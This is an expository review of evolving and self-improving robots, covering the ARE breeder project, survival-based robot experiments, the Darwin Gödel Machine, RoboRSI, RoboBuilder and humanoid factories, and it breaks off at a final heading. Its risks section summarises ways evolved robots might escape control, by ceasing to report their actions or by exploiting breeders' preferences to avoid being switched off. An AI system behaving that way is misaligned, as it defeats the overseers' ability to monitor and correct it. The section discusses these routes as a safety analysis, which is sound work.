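Gusz Eiben, who argued together with Ellery that lunar replicators should make exact copies, also works on robots that do evolve. He is a computer scientist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and took part in the Autonomous Robot Evolution project with researchers in York, Bristol and Edinburgh. In their plan, robots vary and pass on traits, but people set the criteria for success and control the only facility that can build new robots. This is a breeder scenario, unlike an ecosystem scenario, in which robots succeed by surviving and copying themselves in an open environment without human control. In Digital Trends' *Evolving, self-replicating robots are here* (2021), Alan Winfield, a roboticist in the project, compared the work to the artificial selection that farmers have practised for millennia. According to The Conversation, the first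 planned use was cleaning up old waste in nuclear reactors, which is dangerous and expensive work for people.

### From genome to working robot

The project followed the Triangle of Life, a scheme that Eiben and colleagues published in 2013. Each side of the triangle is a stage in a robot's life. Morphogenesis runs from the creation of a new genome to the finished robot, infancy lasts until the robot has learned some basic skills, and in mature life it works and may become a parent. An EvoSphere is a site with a facility for each stage. Hale, Buchanan and colleagues, in *The ARE Robot Fabricator*, set out the plan for one in 2019, and Angus, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Practical hardware for evolvable robots*, describe the fabricator that the project built. One generation should go as follows:

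1. A program makes a new genome by mutating one parent's genome or mixing two. The genome determines the shape of the body, the position of the parts and the robot's first controller.
2. Another program checks whether the fabricator could build this robot.
3. A 3D printer makes a plastic skeleton. A robot arm pushes in a "head" that contains a battery and a small computer, clips on ready-made wheels, sensors, jointed legs or castors, and plugs their cables into the head. The controller arrives by wireless.
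4. In a training area, the newborn robot practises simple tasks while a learning algorithm fits the controller to the body.
5. Robots that learn well enough move to an arena and attempt the real task. The others never become parents.
6. The most successful robots supply genomes for the next generation. A person, a program or the robots themselves could choose the mates.
7. The fabricator reuses the heads, wheels and other parts of discarded robots.

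A simulated population evolves alongside the physical one and uses the same kind of genome, so a physical robot can have offspring with a simulated one. Hale and colleagues expected hundreds of simulated generations to pass while one physical robot went through its tests. They therefore planned to give the physical results more weight.

In von Neumann's terms, these robots correspond only to the device F. The constructor, copier and controller are in the fabricator and its computers. The robots' genome does not describe these parts, so mutations can neither damage nor improve them.

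For ethical and safety reasons, Hale and colleagues chose central production over robots that copy themselves, divide, lay eggs or become pregnant. They regard the fabricator as an emergency switch, because shutting it down stops evolution. This conflicts slightly with Eiben's earlier view of how physical evolution should work. In *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution*, Nitschke and Eiben recall a 2012 paper in which Eiben and others asked for reproduction without an overseeing manager, with robots choosing their own mates. The two ideas are compatible if the robots choose their mates and the facility builds the offspring, but the facility could then refuse any pairing.

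### Three ways to deal with the reality gap

A robot that walks well in a simulator may slip or fall over in a laboratory, because no simulator gets friction, motors and batteries exactly right. Engineers call this loss of performance the reality gap. Evolution can widen the gap, since it favours whatever scores well, including movements that work only because of a flaw in the simulator.

In 2000, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack tried to narrow the gap between simulation and reality by keeping their robots simple. They evolved bodies and controllers together in simulation, using only elementary building blocks, and then printed a few of the results. The *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (2017) explains that each body was printed in one piece, with thin plastic supports that broke at the first movement. People then snapped in the motors. Three physical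 machines behaved like their simulated versions, but they had no sensors, so they could not react to anything unexpected. Hale and colleagues point out that evolution stopped once the robots were built, since nothing that happened to the physical machines affected later designs.

In an experiment published in 2002, Richard Watson and colleagues evolved controllers directly on eight small robots, without simulation. The robots shared a pen and had to drive towards a light. The better a robot did, the more often it broadcast parts of its controller, and the less likely it was to replace its own settings with those it received. No central computer ranked or paired the robots. Watson and colleagues called this embodied evolution. It closes the reality gap for controllers, but the robots' bodies stayed the same, and "mating" produced no new robots.

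The third way is to build every body that the evolutionary algorithm generates. Luzius Brodbeck and colleagues did this in 2015 with a "mother robot", an arm that glued cube-shaped modules together and tested how well each result moved. It built 500 robots over five evolutionary runs, each with ten generations of ten robots. The genome listed the building steps instead of the finished shape, which made it easier to avoid impossible designs, and 96 percent of the robots were feasible. All of them used the same type of motor, and none had sensors. The arm built and tested them one at a time, so they never interacted or competed directly.

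The Robot Baby Project of 2016, a smaller trial of the Triangle of Life, put parents and offspring in the same space, but people assembled the robots by hand. The goal of the Autonomous Robot Evolution project was to combine these advances, with automatic construction, sensors, and physical tests that would influence later generations.

### When body and brain do not match

If evolution changes only the controller, every offspring has a body that its parents' controllers can already drive. If evolution also changes the body, the offspring may inherit a controller that does not fit it. For example, if one parent walks on four long legs and the other rolls on two wheels with a leg for steering, their offspring might get the first parent's legs and a controller suited mostly to turning wheels. *Comparing lifetime learning methods for morphologically evolving robots* (2022) points out that this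 can happen even if each parent's own body and controller match perfectly.

Selection can then reject a good body because of a bad controller. *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* (2025) reports this kind of failure in simulated soft robots, where evolution repeatedly failed to select the bodies that could have performed best. The infancy stage is meant to prevent this by letting each newborn practise before anyone judges it. But as *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2021) notes, practice adds several tests for every newborn, and a physical robot has to carry them out in real time.

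Offspring could perform better from the start if they inherited what their parents had learned. *Machine Zygote* (2026) describes 2023 work in which Luo and colleagues translated learned controller settings back into the genome for offspring to inherit. Von Neumann had imagined this kind of inheritance. It should help most when the offspring's body is similar to the parent's, since what a robot learns about controlling long legs is of little use to one on wheels.

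### What the fabricator could build

In 2019 a person still had to carry the skeleton from the printer to the assembly area and attach the wheels. By 2023 the fabricator could turn a digital design into a finished robot without human help. But Angus and colleagues present their article as lessons, not as a successful system for others to copy. Besides the problem of the reality gap, they found that many robots that evolve easily in simulation cannot exist as working machines.

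Some of the limits came from the printer. Its build plate was 28 centimetres across, but the socket for the head took up 13 centimetres, leaving a margin of about 7.5 centimetres on each side. The underside of every robot had to be flat because the printer builds upwards from a plate. That ruled out changes to the underside's shape, which might have helped most because the underside determines how a robot gets over obstacles.

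Electrical power was a more complicated limit. In a leg with two joints, the current for the outer joint passes through two cables, and the current for the inner joint passes through only the first. Each cable has a resistance of about 1 ohm, and the joints' electronics fail if more than about 2 volts are lost on the way. With *I*₁ and *I*₂ for the currents in amperes that the inner and outer joints draw, the loss is (*I*₁ + *I*₂) + *I*₂, so the leg works only if

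*I*₁ + 2*I*₂ ≤ 2.

If the inner joint draws its maximum of 1.25 amperes, the outer one can draw at most about 0.37. Power used at the end of the leg counts twice as much against the limit as power used near the body, and power for a third joint would count even more. The project allowed no more than two joints per leg, which excluded the snake-like robots that other groups had evolved in simulation.

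Angus and colleagues tried two ways to keep evolution within these limits. The first gave impossible designs the lowest score, but this cut off so many family lines that a few survivors took over the population. The second used a program to repair each design, for example by removing overhanging plastic. This preserved more variety, but a small change in the genome could then have no effect or a very large one. Offspring resembled their parents less, which weakened the heredity that selection depends on.

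The process produced many flat, ring-shaped robots. The designers had required a ring of plastic around every head so that the wheels and sensors could always be attached, and the narrow margin left little room for anything else. One robot evolved a wedge-shaped body that let it nudge its way around corners without sensing them. This was a small success, but the kind the project was looking for, since the body's shape did a job that would otherwise need a sensor and a program.

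### Back to simulation

Angus and colleagues still describe combining simulated and physical evolution as a goal, and they report no series of physical generations. Most of the work published since then has gone back to simulation. In *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity*, Le Goff, Smith and Hart (2026) use the project's parts and its limit of eight components per robot, but all their robots are virtual. Each run tests 10,000 designs, scoring each robot by the share of an arena it visits in 20 minutes.

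The researchers changed two things to get more variety. First, they described the body with a few adjustable geometric shapes instead of a neural network. Second, they grouped designs by features such as height and number of wheels and kept the best in each group, so a good wheeled robot could not displace a mediocre one with legs. A run on flat ground then produced nearly 4,000 distinct kinds of robot, compared with about 480 under the older method. However, the best robots were no better at exploring. They covered about half of the flat arena and less than a fifth of one with cracks in the floor. Most of the top robots on flat ground had wheels and at most one leg, while those in the cracked arena usually had one to three legs.

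Le Goff and colleagues also left out the learning stage. Their controller adjusts itself as the robot moves, selecting actions that have large but predictable effects on the sensors. It uses both criteria because selecting only for large effects would make the robot thrash about, while selecting only for predictability would keep it still. The controller works with any body and needs no separate training, so it is possible to test 10,000 designs in about 40 hours on 64 processors.

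The same run would be impractical with physical robots. Testing them one at a time would take 139 days, and printing their skeletons, at five hours each, would take a single printer nearly six years. *Real-World Robot Evolution* identifies this as the central difficulty, since evolution in the real world can work only if it needs very few trials. Using more printers would help, but it would also require more motors, batteries and people to make repairs.

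Other groups have become better at moving finished designs into the physical world. *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (2026) evolved simulated robots that rotate, flip or pick up objects, hold a hammer or hang from a bar. In simulation, the controllers were given the object's exact position. The winning designs then got a new controller that used only joint positions and its own previous commands, and was trained further under randomly varied physical conditions. This controller ran on a printed robot without more training. The reality gap is evidently smaller than it was in 2000, but the robots are still built only after evolution has finished. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly notes that a well-known 2021 experiment evolved bodies only in simulation, so it does not show that working robots can redesign their own hardware. Some groups now use language models to propose the variations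 in robot designs, but people still build the robots.

No bred robot can build another one. The fabricator builds them, and people supply it with plastic, motors, batteries and computers. In *AutoFac*, Nitschke and Howard (2021) propose a factory for the deep sea or another planet that would design robots, recycle them and run for years by itself, but even this would start with a stock of materials from people. Breeding also needs many generations to achieve much. Ten generations of breeding would improve sheep but not turn them into another kind of animal, and the longest physical run described here, the mother robot's, had ten.

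### Survival instead of a score

In all these experiments except Watson's, a program measured each robot and decided which ones would reproduce. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Energy as a Common Currency for Understanding Embodied Evolution* that a score can hide what matters for survival. Two robots may travel the same distance, but if one uses far more energy, only the other could keep going on a limited supply. Xie and colleagues would judge robots partly by how long they last.

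In *Robots as models of evolving systems*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2022), a Chinese and American group, put 50 wheeled robots on a board of coloured lights about four metres square. Red, green and blue light served as three kinds of food. A camera above the board tracked the robots, and a computer dimmed the light around each one as if the robot were eating it. The light recovered slowly after the robot moved away. A robot that could not get out of a dark patch stopped, which counted as death.

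The robots inherited only their response to colour. Each had two copies of a gene for red, two for green and two for blue. Each copy had a value from 0 to 127 and could be active or inactive. A robot's sensitivity to a colour was the sum of the active values for that colour divided by 254, so copies of 100 and 27 gave a sensitivity of 0.5 if both were active and 0.39 if only the first was. The more sensitive the robot, the faster it drove towards brighter light of that colour. A robot with all six copies inactive stayed where it was and died after five seconds unless a mutation saved it.

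When a living robot met a dead one, it could send the dead robot a copy of half its own genes by infrared signal. After a second donation from a different robot, the dead robot restarted with the combined genes. Wang and colleagues call this a form of altruism, but it seems closer to ordinary reproduction, because the donor keeps all its genes and gains a descendant.

A gene spread if its carriers stayed alive and met dead robots to copy it into, without anyone ranking the robots. This is closer to natural selection than anything in the Autonomous Robot Evolution project. It is still not an ecosystem scenario, because the experimenters decided what the robots could eat, how quickly they starved and what each gene did, and the population could not exceed the 50 bodies that people had built. Wang and colleagues regret that their robots cannot rebuild themselves from basic materials, and cite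 Dneprov's story about the crabs.

They expected mutation to have a complicated effect. In their simplified model, the share of robots alive in a steady, evenly lit world is roughly

1 − *a* × (*m*/*b*) × e^(−*cm*),

where *m* is the mutation rate, *b* the rate of breeding, and *a* and *c* are constants. The number of deaths is greatest at *m* = 1/*c*, so a medium mutation rate is the worst. If mutations are rare, good genes seldom go bad. If they are very common, a robot with bad genes will probably mutate again before it starves. The experiment on a constant white board did show such a dangerous middle range, in which the robots nearly died out.

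The dangerous range became wider when the colours changed in a regular cycle, and much wider when they changed at random. In one version of the random world, the robots survived best without mutation, perhaps because the lights changed again before a useful gene could spread. The populations that ended with less genetic variety also had fewer survivors. These results make the experiment more useful as a study of extinction than as an example of machines improving. They also suggest that removing the score does not by itself lead to improvement, even when the robots vary, inherit and compete.

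### The risks of breeding robots

*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021), which members of Eiben's group wrote with colleagues in ecology and philosophy, describes three dangers. Robots might multiply until they use up space, energy or materials. They might become good at their task in ways that harm people, for example by taking houses apart for the stones or cutting up car tyres for the rubber. Or they might come to dominate people without violence, by being so capable and reliable that they end up arranging people's lives as parents arrange a child's. None of this requires superintelligence, since large numbers of robots as clever as insects could do serious damage.

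A central birth facility is a good safeguard against runaway reproduction. Ten printers that need five hours per robot can make at most 48 robots a day, however many already exist. Staff can also inspect each genome before building the robot and test each newborn before releasing it. The facility is a weaker safeguard against harmful behavior, which may appear only after a robot has left.

Eiben and colleagues also consider how robots might escape control. They think robots are very unlikely to find a way to reproduce elsewhere, but suggest controlling the supply of an essential ingredient in case they do. They find it more realistic that robots might stop reporting what they do, and propose a compulsory recorder like an aircraft's. Escaping this way would be difficult while the facility chose parents by their reported results, because a robot that stopped reporting would have no score and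 therefore no offspring. It would become easier if robots chose their own mates. Building fixed values into the robots would not be enough, because the values could mutate and someone would have to check them in every generation.

The third escape route depends on human preferences. If a robot happened to have big eyes or an appealing way of moving, its breeders might give it extra energy, let it reproduce, or hesitate to switch it off. Robots with their own genomes could evolve to exploit these preferences without anyone intending it, much as some orchids evolved to deceive bees.

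It would also be hard to say who was responsible for the harm. Engineers would have designed the process that produced the robot, not the robot itself, which Eiben and colleagues call second-order engineering. They adopt a standard that requires the robots' behaviour to follow human interests and at least one person to understand the process and its moral significance. They concede that nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to meet the second condition.

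Finally, they ask whether stopping the evolution of such robots would be more like switching off a machine or killing a living being. They suggest that people may feel obligations to robots that reproduce and have evolved, as they do to whales or dogs. People may well feel this, but reproduction and descent seem weak grounds for an obligation. Penrose's wooden blocks also reproduce, and nobody feels obligations to them. Evidence that a robot could suffer would be a much better reason, and selecting robots for how far they can crawl gives no particular reason to expect that they could.

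## Robots that rewrite their own skills and designs

When Taylor and Dorin looked for scientific work on self-designing machines in 2020, the closest they found was research, such as Richard Laing's, on machines that pass on changes acquired during their lives. *The Next Evolution* also suggests forms of inheritance that engineers could try in robots, including teaching between generations and mutations aimed at a goal. Language models have since made such ideas much easier to test, because they can write working code. An AI agent (a language model that can use tools) can read the record of a failure, suggest a cause and rewrite the code responsible. By late 2026, such agents had revised the skills of one physical robot and redesigned the bodies of others, but no robot had designed and built its own successor.

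### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code, but only after proving that the change will help. In practice, nobody can prove this for a complicated program. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced proof with testing. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model, which never changes, and a program that gives the model its tools and instructions. The archive starts with one simple agent, and then three steps repeat:

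1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

One run on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, lasted 80 rounds and took about two weeks. The first agent solved 20 percent of the problems, and the best one solved 50 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

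The later agents also seem to have been better at making improvements. In a comparison run where the first agent did all the rewriting, progress soon levelled off. The archive mattered too. A version that always built on the newest agent did less well, and the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents.

Part of the apparent gain was luck. The best agent scored 38 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the system used for selection, but 30.7 percent on the full set. Selecting by a noisy score also favors agents that happen to suit those particular tasks.

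The agents meet Lewontin's conditions, since offspring inherit most of their parent's code with some changes, and those that score well reproduce more. Because the parent designs each change, the process combines self-design with selection. It is also a breeder scenario, because people chose the tests and the agents could not edit the rules for picking parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which goes further by also considering an agent's whole line of descendants.

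 According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), another system, Hyperagents, lets agents edit the procedure by which they modify themselves.

### A robot that revises its skills

*RoboRSI* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop to robots. It stores a robot's skills as a library of short programs. Some do basic jobs such as moving the arm, and others combine these into longer tasks. Each skill has a test of whether it worked. To pass the test for placing an object, the robot must reach the target, open its gripper and confirm the release.

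One AI agent manages the library, a second plans, a third carries out the plan, and a fourth reviews the result. After a failure, the reviewer looks for the earliest step that went wrong and rewrites only the skills responsible for it. The manager releases the new version if it passes a set of tests, which for the physical robot include replaying records of the four most recent runs.

The first error in a failed run can occur well before the visible one. In run 25, the physical robot held a food wrapper over the correct bin but never let go. Earlier, the arm's software had reported that the arm missed its target position by 5.2 centimetres, although video showed it in the right place. The agents used up their permitted tool calls trying to recover, and sent the gripper an incomplete set of release instructions. The revised skill rechecks the arm's position after a reported miss and fetches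 the complete instructions from memory, and the next placement succeeded.

In simulation, RoboRSI beat the strongest rival on four sets of tasks, by 2.7 to 11 percentage points. The largest gap was on LIBERO-PRO, where RoboRSI succeeded in 49.5 percent of attempts and OpenETA, an agent that does not revise its skills, succeeded in 38.5 percent. It is unclear how much of the lead came from self-improvement, because RoboRSI also checks its work more carefully. About two thirds of OpenETA's failures and a tenth of RoboRSI's came from declaring a task finished too early.

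Wen and colleagues also let RoboRSI work without human guidance for a day. In five rounds, the number of LIBERO-PRO tasks it had solved at least once rose from 43 to 80 out of 120. But OpenETA, which learns nothing between attempts, also solved 80 at least once when it had five attempts at each task. A better test compared 600 matched pairs of attempts, with and without the longer skills that RoboRSI had assembled from earlier successes. Those skills raised the success rate from 21.5 to 29 percent.

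The physical robot, a wheeled base with one arm, tidied objects from a floor in 104 runs over 24 hours. It placed nothing in the earliest of the ten runs that Wen and colleagues plot, but completed the whole task in some later runs. In one demonstration it placed all five objects in one layout and all four in another, with no change to its code between the two. These results show that the loop can work on a real robot, but not how much the robot improved, because the tasks varied and the researchers chose the ten plotted runs afterwards.

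People still set the goals, rearranged the scene before every run and confirmed the placements. In 4 of the 53 cases that Wen and colleagues classified as prompting a revision, people also supplied knowledge that the records did not contain. In one, an operator set a safe speed for approaching an object. In another, an operator ruled that a wrapper lying beside the bin counted as a failure.

### Remembering and redesigning bodies

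RoboRSI does not change the robot's body. Evolutionary searches for new bodies, like those in the breeding experiments, usually keep the best designs but not the reasons others failed. *When Search Becomes Memory* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Robotist, a system meant to preserve those reasons. It designs flat simulated robots on a grid of rigid, soft and contracting squares. After each batch of tests, a language model writes down rules, such as using a rigid side frame to steady the moving columns, and records the designs that support them. The rules guide 15 of the next 25 designs, and random mutation produces the other 10.

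The rules helped in designing larger robots. Auto-Robotist learned them on grids of 25 squares and then applied them to grids of 100. In a carrying task, its best large robots scored 7.22 on average, against 1.38 for an ordinary evolutionary search. Simply enlarging its best small carrier gave a score of only 0.16. However, the language model was also given that small robot as an example. With the rules alone, it beat ordinary search on three of seven tasks. The method is a promising way to pass on design knowledge, but nobody has yet built any of these robots.

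In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) built the robots that AI agents designed. They gave four agents construction-toy parts and motors, and let them design one 3D-printed part. Each robot had to cross an obstacle, such as a wall, a narrow bridge or a rope, using a fixed sequence of motor commands and no sensors.

At first, 15 designs passed in simulation, but none crossed the real course in 44 tries. One of the agents then requested measurements of the parts and compared videos of real runs with the simulation. This showed that one kind of pin held less than a fifth as firmly in reality as in the simulator. With the corrected simulator, 66 percent of new designs that passed in simulation also crossed the real course.

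On the two easier levels of difficulty, the success rate was 73 percent, which left 18 failures. The agent responsible for each failure received the video, could correct its own copy of the simulator, and designed a new robot. In one case, spoked wheels had spun against a ridge without climbing it. The agent lowered the friction in its simulator until the old design failed there too, then replaced the wheels with rotating legs driven by a worm gear, and the new robot crossed the ridge. After one such round, five failures remained and the success rate was 93 percent.

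The retests used the same courses, so they measure how well agents repair a known failure, not whether they have become better designers. Much of the agents' skill seems to have come from their original training. The strongest agent succeeded with its first idea in 57 percent of its runs, while an evolutionary search with the same number of simulations solved nothing.

These robots also did not help design themselves. A robot that climbs better does not make the agent that designed it any smarter, so the improvement cannot feed back as it can in the Darwin Gödel Machine. RoboRSI has the same limitation, because its skills improve but the language model that rewrites them does not. In a separate test, RoboRSI's success rate on LIBERO-PRO ranged from 38 to 49 percent across three OpenAI models, a gap about as large as its lead over OpenETA.

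### What a new robot inherits

People use "self-improvement" for learning within one robot's life, for sharing skills across a fleet, and for designing a better successor. These processes affect later robots in different ways:

| Process | What changes | How a new robot gets the change | New hardware needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning within one life | One robot's skills or control settings | Someone, or the robot, must copy them | No |
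| Sharing across a fleet | Software on many existing robots | The factory installs the latest version | No |
| Designing a successor | The description of the next robot | The builder follows the new description | Yes, if the body changes |

Animals cannot pass on learned skills through their genes, as Lamarckian inheritance would require, because learning changes the brain but does not write the skill into the DNA of eggs or sperm. Robots can avoid this limit in more than one way. *Machine Zygote* explains that Luo and colleagues' method relied on a mapping that could translate between genome and controller in both directions. RoboRSI's skills need no such translation because they are already programs that another robot might load, though sharing them between robots is still future work.

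Some of what a robot learns is not worth passing on. If a robot's gripper wears smooth and it learns to squeeze harder, a new robot that inherits this habit may crush things. Auto-Robotist reduces a similar problem by recording relations between parts instead of exact positions on the grid. RoboRSI's longer skills likewise recalculate positions each time they run.

A fleet can share an improvement without anyone building a new robot, but sharing also removes variation. If a company sends the same update to every robot, the robots no longer differ in that skill, so selection between them cannot favour one version. Selection instead happens before release, when engineers or automated tests choose between versions of the software.

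### Unitree's "self-evolving" robots

Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, announced a "self-evolving" system in August 2026, the day after its shares began trading in Shanghai. China Daily's *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (2026) quotes the company's chairman, Wang Xingxing, as saying that AI models would search research papers, write control code, test it in simulation and run it on physical robots. AI systems and human engineers would then evaluate the results. TMTPost's *宇树科技王兴兴：公司正在推进让物理AI机器人模型自进化* (2026) adds that Unitree's staff set the rules, constraints and tools.

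In October, 徐 and 刘 (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua, in *宇树科技正预研物理AI自进化大模型*, that the project was still in preliminary research and that the model was to score its own results. TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* described robots that improve "without any input from human engineers", which goes well beyond Wang Xingxing's account in August. Unitree describes automated development of control software, which it could then share across a fleet. The plan does not include robots that design new bodies or build other robots.

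Letting the model score itself may be a weak point. In RoboRSI, a single agent that planned, acted and judged its own attempts solved 9 of 50 simulated tasks, while the system with a separate planner and reviewer solved 36.

According to Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026), Wang Xingxing acknowledged in November that automated self-improvement had advanced more slowly in robotics than in large AI models, but called testing on 10,000 robots entirely manageable. A fleet that size would make testing much faster. Suppose a new skill raises a robot's success rate from 50 to 55 percent. Engineers would need about 1,560 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual statistical standard. At RoboRSI's average of 14 minutes per run, one robot would take 30 days without a break, while a third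 of Unitree's fleet could finish in a quarter of an hour. However, people or machines would also have to set up more than 3,000 scenes.

### Scoring and building successors

Even with fast testing, self-design needs a suitable score. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that does better on coding tests will also be better at rewriting itself. This is reasonable for a coding agent, because rewriting itself is a coding task. The assumption would not hold for a cleaning robot, which can become very good at picking up wrappers without getting better at design. Scoring a robot by the quality of its successors would be more direct, but people or machines would have to build those successors first.

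Building small robots need not take much longer than evolving software. Nehme and colleagues spent an estimated 240 hours building, repairing and testing 135 robots, or about 1.8 hours each. At that rate, one person working 40 hours a week could produce 80 robots in about three and a half weeks. The Darwin Gödel Machine took two weeks to produce 80 agents. Humanoids would take far longer to build, and could not be assembled from a box of bricks.

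The agents in RoboBuilder also had no reason to make their robots easy to build. A typical successful design had 114 pieces, 2.6 times as many as the leanest successful design for the same task, and took about 80 minutes to assemble. In 20 places, an already fitted part blocked the next one. If robots had to build their own successors, a lineage with such awkward designs would leave fewer offspring.

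## Factories where humanoid robots help build humanoid robots

People assembled RoboBuilder's small robots by hand. UBTECH, a Chinese robot maker, opened a factory in September 2026 that it says can make a human-sized robot every ten minutes, with humanoid robots doing some of the work. The company calls this "robots building robots". Several rivals are building similar plants, and some writers expect such factories to eventually double the world's industry every year or two.

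### UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou

The factory is in Liuzhou, in southern China, and makes two series of industrial humanoids, the Walker S and the Cruzr. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) gives its capacity as 10,000 robots a year. Kanchwala (2026), in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, describes how the work is divided, based on UBTECH's own announcement. Cruzr robots unload, stack and carry materials. Final assembly uses robot arms, driverless vehicles, rotating worktables and power-assisted manipulators. Each finished robot then goes through more than four hours of tests and a visual inspection.

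The humanoids here carry parts, while people and other machines do the assembly. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) mentions human staff working beside the robots. The manipulators also suggest that people help with final assembly, since such a device normally carries the weight of a part while a person guides it.

The two headline figures imply rather short working hours:

10,000 robots × 10 minutes = 100,000 minutes, or about 1,667 hours a year.

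UBTECH's factory could build 10,000 robots in about 208 eight-hour days, or roughly a year of single shifts. If the line ran day and night all year, it would produce more than 52,000. CnTechPost's *Automated factory capable of building 1 robot every 30 minutes* (2026) describes an earlier plant in Guangdong, built by Leju Robotics and a partner, that also has a capacity of over 10,000 robots a year. At 30 minutes per robot, it would need about 5,000 hours to build 10,000. Leju's plant opened in March, so UBTECH's claim to have the first factory of this kind holds only if the words "intelligent" and "industrial" exclude Leju's.

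UBTECH may not need longer hours yet. It sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, which the new line could build in about 154 hours at its rated speed. Capacity has grown faster than the company planned in November 2025, when it was aiming for 5,000 robots a year in 2026 and 10,000 only in 2027.

### XPENG, Agile Robots and Tesla

The car maker XPENG started its production line in Guangzhou in the same month, and its first IRON robot walked off the line. According to XPENG (2026), automation covers more than 80 percent of the plant's core processes. That figure is a share of processes rather than labour hours, so the remaining processes could still take most of the work. XPENG has not announced any role for IRON in the plant's production. The robot's first jobs will be guided tours, shopping assistance and patrols on XPENG's own premises.

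Agile Robots' plant near Munich may be the one where robots do most of the assembling. *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) describes production lines where robots put other robots together, while people still assemble the hands and do the final assembly.

Tesla has converted the part of its Fremont factory that used to make the Model S and Model X. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that output of Tesla's Optimus robot rose from a few dozen a week in the spring to several hundred a week in August. Tesla uses most of these robots for testing, training and collecting data. Those that work in its factories do specific tasks in supervised areas. The robots' hands are fragile, and suppliers have trouble maintaining quality at high volume.

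| Company | Output so far | Target |
|---|---|---|
| UBTECH | 921 full-size robots sold in the first half of 2026, before the plant opened | 10,000 a year |
| XPENG | First robot off the line in September 2026 | Over 1,000 a month, then a million a year by 2030 |
| Agile Robots | More than 20,000 automation systems of all kinds | Thousands of units in 2026 |
| Tesla | Several hundred a week in August 2026 | A million a year at Fremont |

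Production targets in this industry deserve some suspicion. In October 2025 Tesla planned to have a line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026. A year later, Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reported that most of the line was in place but that Elon Musk expected to need "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate. EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) reported that by December his estimate for large-scale production was around the last quarter of 2027. If the "several hundred" robots Tesla was building each week in August means 500, it was at less than 3 percent of its target rate. Electrek's *XPeng starts IRON humanoid robot production as Tesla Optimus stalls* (2026) also points out that one robot walking off a line is not mass production.

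### Where the parts come from

None of these plants comes close to passing Freitas and Merkle's parts-list test for production closure.

Chips are the clearest gap. *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (Tesla North, 2025) reports that Tesla is developing the AI5, its next chip for robots and cars, with Samsung and TSMC. XPENG puts three chips of its own design in each IRON, but a company can design a chip without owning the plant that makes it. Tesla has begun choosing sites and buying equipment for semiconductor manufacturing. If this succeeds, Tesla would make its own chips but still buy the machines that make them.

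Motors are easier to make, but each one needs a reducer, a gearbox that turns its fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, compared the world's output of robot parts with what one fairly simple humanoid needs. They found that reducers would run out first. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, the type used in load-bearing joints such as the thighs, and their humanoid needs six:

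3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

| Part | Humanoids a year, if all existing supply went to them |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

A million Optimus robots built this way would need twice the world's current output of planetary reducers. Optimus also has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that hands this complex could triple the demand for reducers or more. Bearings and batteries are plentiful by comparison. Factories make tens of billions of bearings and about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year. If each humanoid carried 2 kilowatt-hours, a million of them would use a thousandth of the year's battery output.

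But robots may be unable to make a part even when it is plentiful. UBTECH's humanoids make no bearings, batteries, motors or chips. These parts come from specialised factories, which use machine tools made in other factories, and people run nearly all of these factories. Robots can load and unload machine tools, and this is probably the job in the supply chain that today's humanoids are closest to doing. Humanoids could also help install solar panels, but for now the factories' electricity depends on a power industry that humanoids did not build.

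Tesla is moving towards closure. According to a transcript from AllMind, Musk told investors that Optimus has "no supply chain", so Tesla has had to create one or make the parts itself. StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) describes plans for another plant in Austin that would make some of its own circuit boards and, eventually, 10 million robots a year. This would give the factory, but not the robots themselves, more of the abilities needed to make copies of the robots.

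The humanoids' reproduction is therefore scaffolded, and they contribute even less to it than a virus does to its own. UBTECH's plant could continue production without the Cruzrs by having people and forklifts carry the materials, but the Cruzrs could build nothing without the people and the assembly equipment. The Cruzrs also carry parts for Walkers, so a Cruzr that carried materials faster would help the factory produce more of both models, and its own design would gain no advantage over the Walker's.

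### The argument for an industrial explosion

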